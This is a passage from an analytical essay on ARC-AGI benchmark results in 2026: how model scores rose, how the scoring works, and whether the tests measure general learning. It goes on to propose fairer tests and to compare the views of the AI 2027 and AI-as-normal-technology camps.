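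Very small systems can also do well on ARC-AGI-2 if they are built for it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. The best score in the contest a year earlier was 24%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* confirms that the 2026 winner reached 91.25% with open-source software and no internet access. Whatever ability these puzzles once required from a general-purpose model, a specialised system can now score highly on them without being generally intelligent.

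### From 1% to 100% in a few months

In May 2026 the foundation analysed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to play ARC-AGI-3 games, on which both models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude noticed that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to align the container before pouring to copy a target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout or Frogger and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

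GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at the start of September. Scores rose this quickly even though the failures had looked like the kind of evidence critics want. Two companies' models had made the same systematic errors, plausibly because they could describe details but not combine them into a working picture of the game.

The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, had called the 7.8% score scandalously bad, because people find the games fairly easy, but also scandalously good, because the previous GPT model had scored 0.43%. He added that models would max out the test by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued, but it took them less than two months.

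Part of the jump could be an effect of scoring, as in the emergence dispute. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model's score on each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, then squared and capped at 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Halving the number of actions a model takes can therefore quadruple its score.

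But this can't explain most of the rise. The foundation planned to stop models after five times the human number, and with that limit every completed level earns at least 4%. A model that scores below 1% must be failing to finish most levels, and the May analysis shows it often hadn't understood the game at all.

Astra seems to have gained much of the ability that its predecessors lacked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself compact notes about each game's objects and rules and its own plans, in a shorthand it invented as it played. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is impressive, although the median is an easier baseline than the one The Decoder described at launch, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people even once it could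 finish the games, and it reports that this prediction failed.

The score depends heavily on the test conditions. Astra got 99.9% only when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra got 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. Faisal gives standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra scored 100% with its own software.

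The higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their own thoughts between moves. According to The Decoder, Chollet allows companies to use general settings open to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark. That seems sensible, because in an earlier experiment researchers built special software that helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game they knew, and the same model scored 0% on a game they didn't. Even the standard scores rose from below 1% to 81% within eight months, so the change was large under either set of conditions.

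Models with similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can score very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Differences in test conditions may explain some of the gap on the games, but probably not most of it. The gap suggests that the games test something the puzzles don't, which some models have and others with similar puzzle scores lack.

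Outsiders don't know how many practice games OpenAI gave Astra in training. If Astra trained on millions of small invented games, it would still have an ability to learn new games, but that is narrower than an ability to learn any new skill.

### A fair test or a moved target?

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before o3's success, and the foundation had started on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2024, before it had released ARC-AGI-2. These dates don't support the simplest version of a complaint critics could make, that the foundation replaces a test whenever AI passes it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, likewise describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed.

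Chollet also said in advance, in spring 2026, that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When the improvement came, the foundation called it a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It also said that Astra was not AGI. That was consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which also means that Semafor's headline overstated what the test could show.

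A stronger complaint is that each new version starts with a failure by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, describes the puzzles as hard for AI yet easy for people, and calls this an important characteristic. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". A score near zero on release day is therefore almost no evidence of a ceiling, for the same reason that a critic's hand-picked error is weak evidence in Section 3.

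How long a version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 16 months (GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026) and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. Three versions are too few to establish a trend, and companies now focus on the puzzles much more than they did in 2019. According to The Decoder, laboratories came to tune their systems to the first version. But if LLMs had a hard limit on learning new rules, the later versions would probably have lasted longer.

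The puzzles have also become harder for people. A person could solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about half a minute. The foundation kept an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, which doesn't mean everyone could. In those tests, 75% of people's attempts at the final puzzles succeeded, and the best models now do better than the average person did. If designers need ever longer and trickier puzzles to find something people can do and AI can't, Chollet's criterion is getting closer to being met, at least for abstract puzzles.

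ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, may not fit the criterion. Faisal reports that it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require original ideas, which most people don't produce on request. It will be a fair successor if ordinary people find the tasks easy. But if only gifted inventors can do them, an AI that fails will have fallen short of a much higher standard.

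Chollet's criterion can also be too strict. It requires proof that nobody can create a certain kind of task, and a single odd question disproves that. In early 2026 the car wash question fit his description well, since most people got it right and most models didn't. But a clever enough search will probably always find something that fools a particular model, as optical illusions fool people. It would be more useful to measure how often models fail. If independent designers wrote a thousand tasks that nearly everybody finds easy, without trying them on any model first, the share that a model failed would show how large the gap was and whether it was closing.

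### Learning on the job

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Simon Frieder, who worked on the winning entry in the 2026 contest, made a similar point in its press release. He judges an AI by how efficiently it can acquire the abilities it needs for new kinds of task, not by how many tasks it can do after training.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this over a few minutes of one game, and the robot test in Section 6 over five rounds of practice, but an employer would care more about what happens over months. One could give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for three months, let both keep notes, and not retrain the model. If the model's mistakes became rarer as quickly as the employee's, and in week ten it still followed a correction made in week one, critics who regard fixed weights as a fundamental limit would have to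 change their minds. Proponents who expect notes and long context to be enough should abandon that view if the model was no better at the end than after its first day.

Astra's results make the first outcome more likely than it seemed in the spring, but only for short tasks with fixed rules. The foundation points out that the games have closed-ended goals and that the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true in office work.

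### Original ideas where nobody can check the answer

The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Human reasoning, it says, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. It concludes that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still well out of reach. The foundation wrote this in spring 2026, before most of that year's mathematical proofs, but those proofs fit its argument quite well because mathematics gives more exact feedback than any other field.

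The paper cites a possible exception, a new result in quantum physics that Steve Hsu published in late 2025 after working with an automated system of reasoning models. But theoretical physics is close to mathematics, and a specialist chose the problem. A much better test would be a field such as history, law or ecology, where it can take years to tell whether an idea is good.

To get evidence sooner, researchers could mix AI proposals with those of respected specialists, remove the names, and ask other specialists which ones they would spend their own time or money on. Critics would have reason to reconsider if the AI proposals were chosen as often as the human ones and later held up as well. Proponents would have reason to reconsider if models kept proving theorems for several years while specialists in other fields kept rejecting their ideas. The nearest existing evidence comes from the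 tests that models designed for METR's staff (Section 7). Those designs improved within a year, but designing a usable test is a much smaller achievement than changing how a field thinks.

### Unpublished tasks

Sotala said he would take LLMs more seriously if larger ones got better at unfamiliar tasks without practising them. Keeping test tasks secret doesn't rule out practice on similar ones, so the ARC-AGI-3 paper recommends that secret tasks differ in kind from any published examples. The game designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

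A test can be stricter if nobody writes the tasks until after the developer has finished the model. The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to this every July, since its problems are new and anyone can try them on models already released. But olympiad problems have a familiar style, and companies train heavily on old ones. A stricter test would use a type of task that didn't exist when training ended, and the developer would state afterwards what related material it had used in training.

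If the next generation did as well on such tasks as on familiar ones of equal difficulty, Sotala or Ruthenis would find it hard to maintain that LLMs only match stored patterns. If scores on familiar tasks kept rising while scores on these stayed flat, proponents would have to accept that much of the recent progress came from wider training rather than better generalisation. ARC-AGI-3 is the best approximation of this test so far, and its results favour the proponents. It would be better evidence if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published what their models were trained on.

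### What the two camps have agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025 and written jointly by people from both sides, sets out where they agree. Both sides thought that models would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks and that AI might still fail regularly at mundane tasks, so neither outcome would settle their dispute. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future.

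Both camps therefore expected a year like 2026, in which models get perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 but agents still fail at jobs that take a few hours. Another perfect score doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, nor does another silly mistake refute Kokotajlo and Lifland.

They differ much more about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Narayanan's framework assumes that no such discontinuity occurs, while *AI 2027* depends on one. So METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled is more relevant to their dispute than any benchmark score. A doubled rate isn't yet a discontinuity, because the speed-up could level off once AI has taken over the research that is easiest to automate. If the rate doubled again within a year without a similar increase in staff or computing power, Narayanan would struggle to call that normal. If it stayed at about double the original rate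 for several years while AI did more and more of the work, the faster forecasts would lose their main support.
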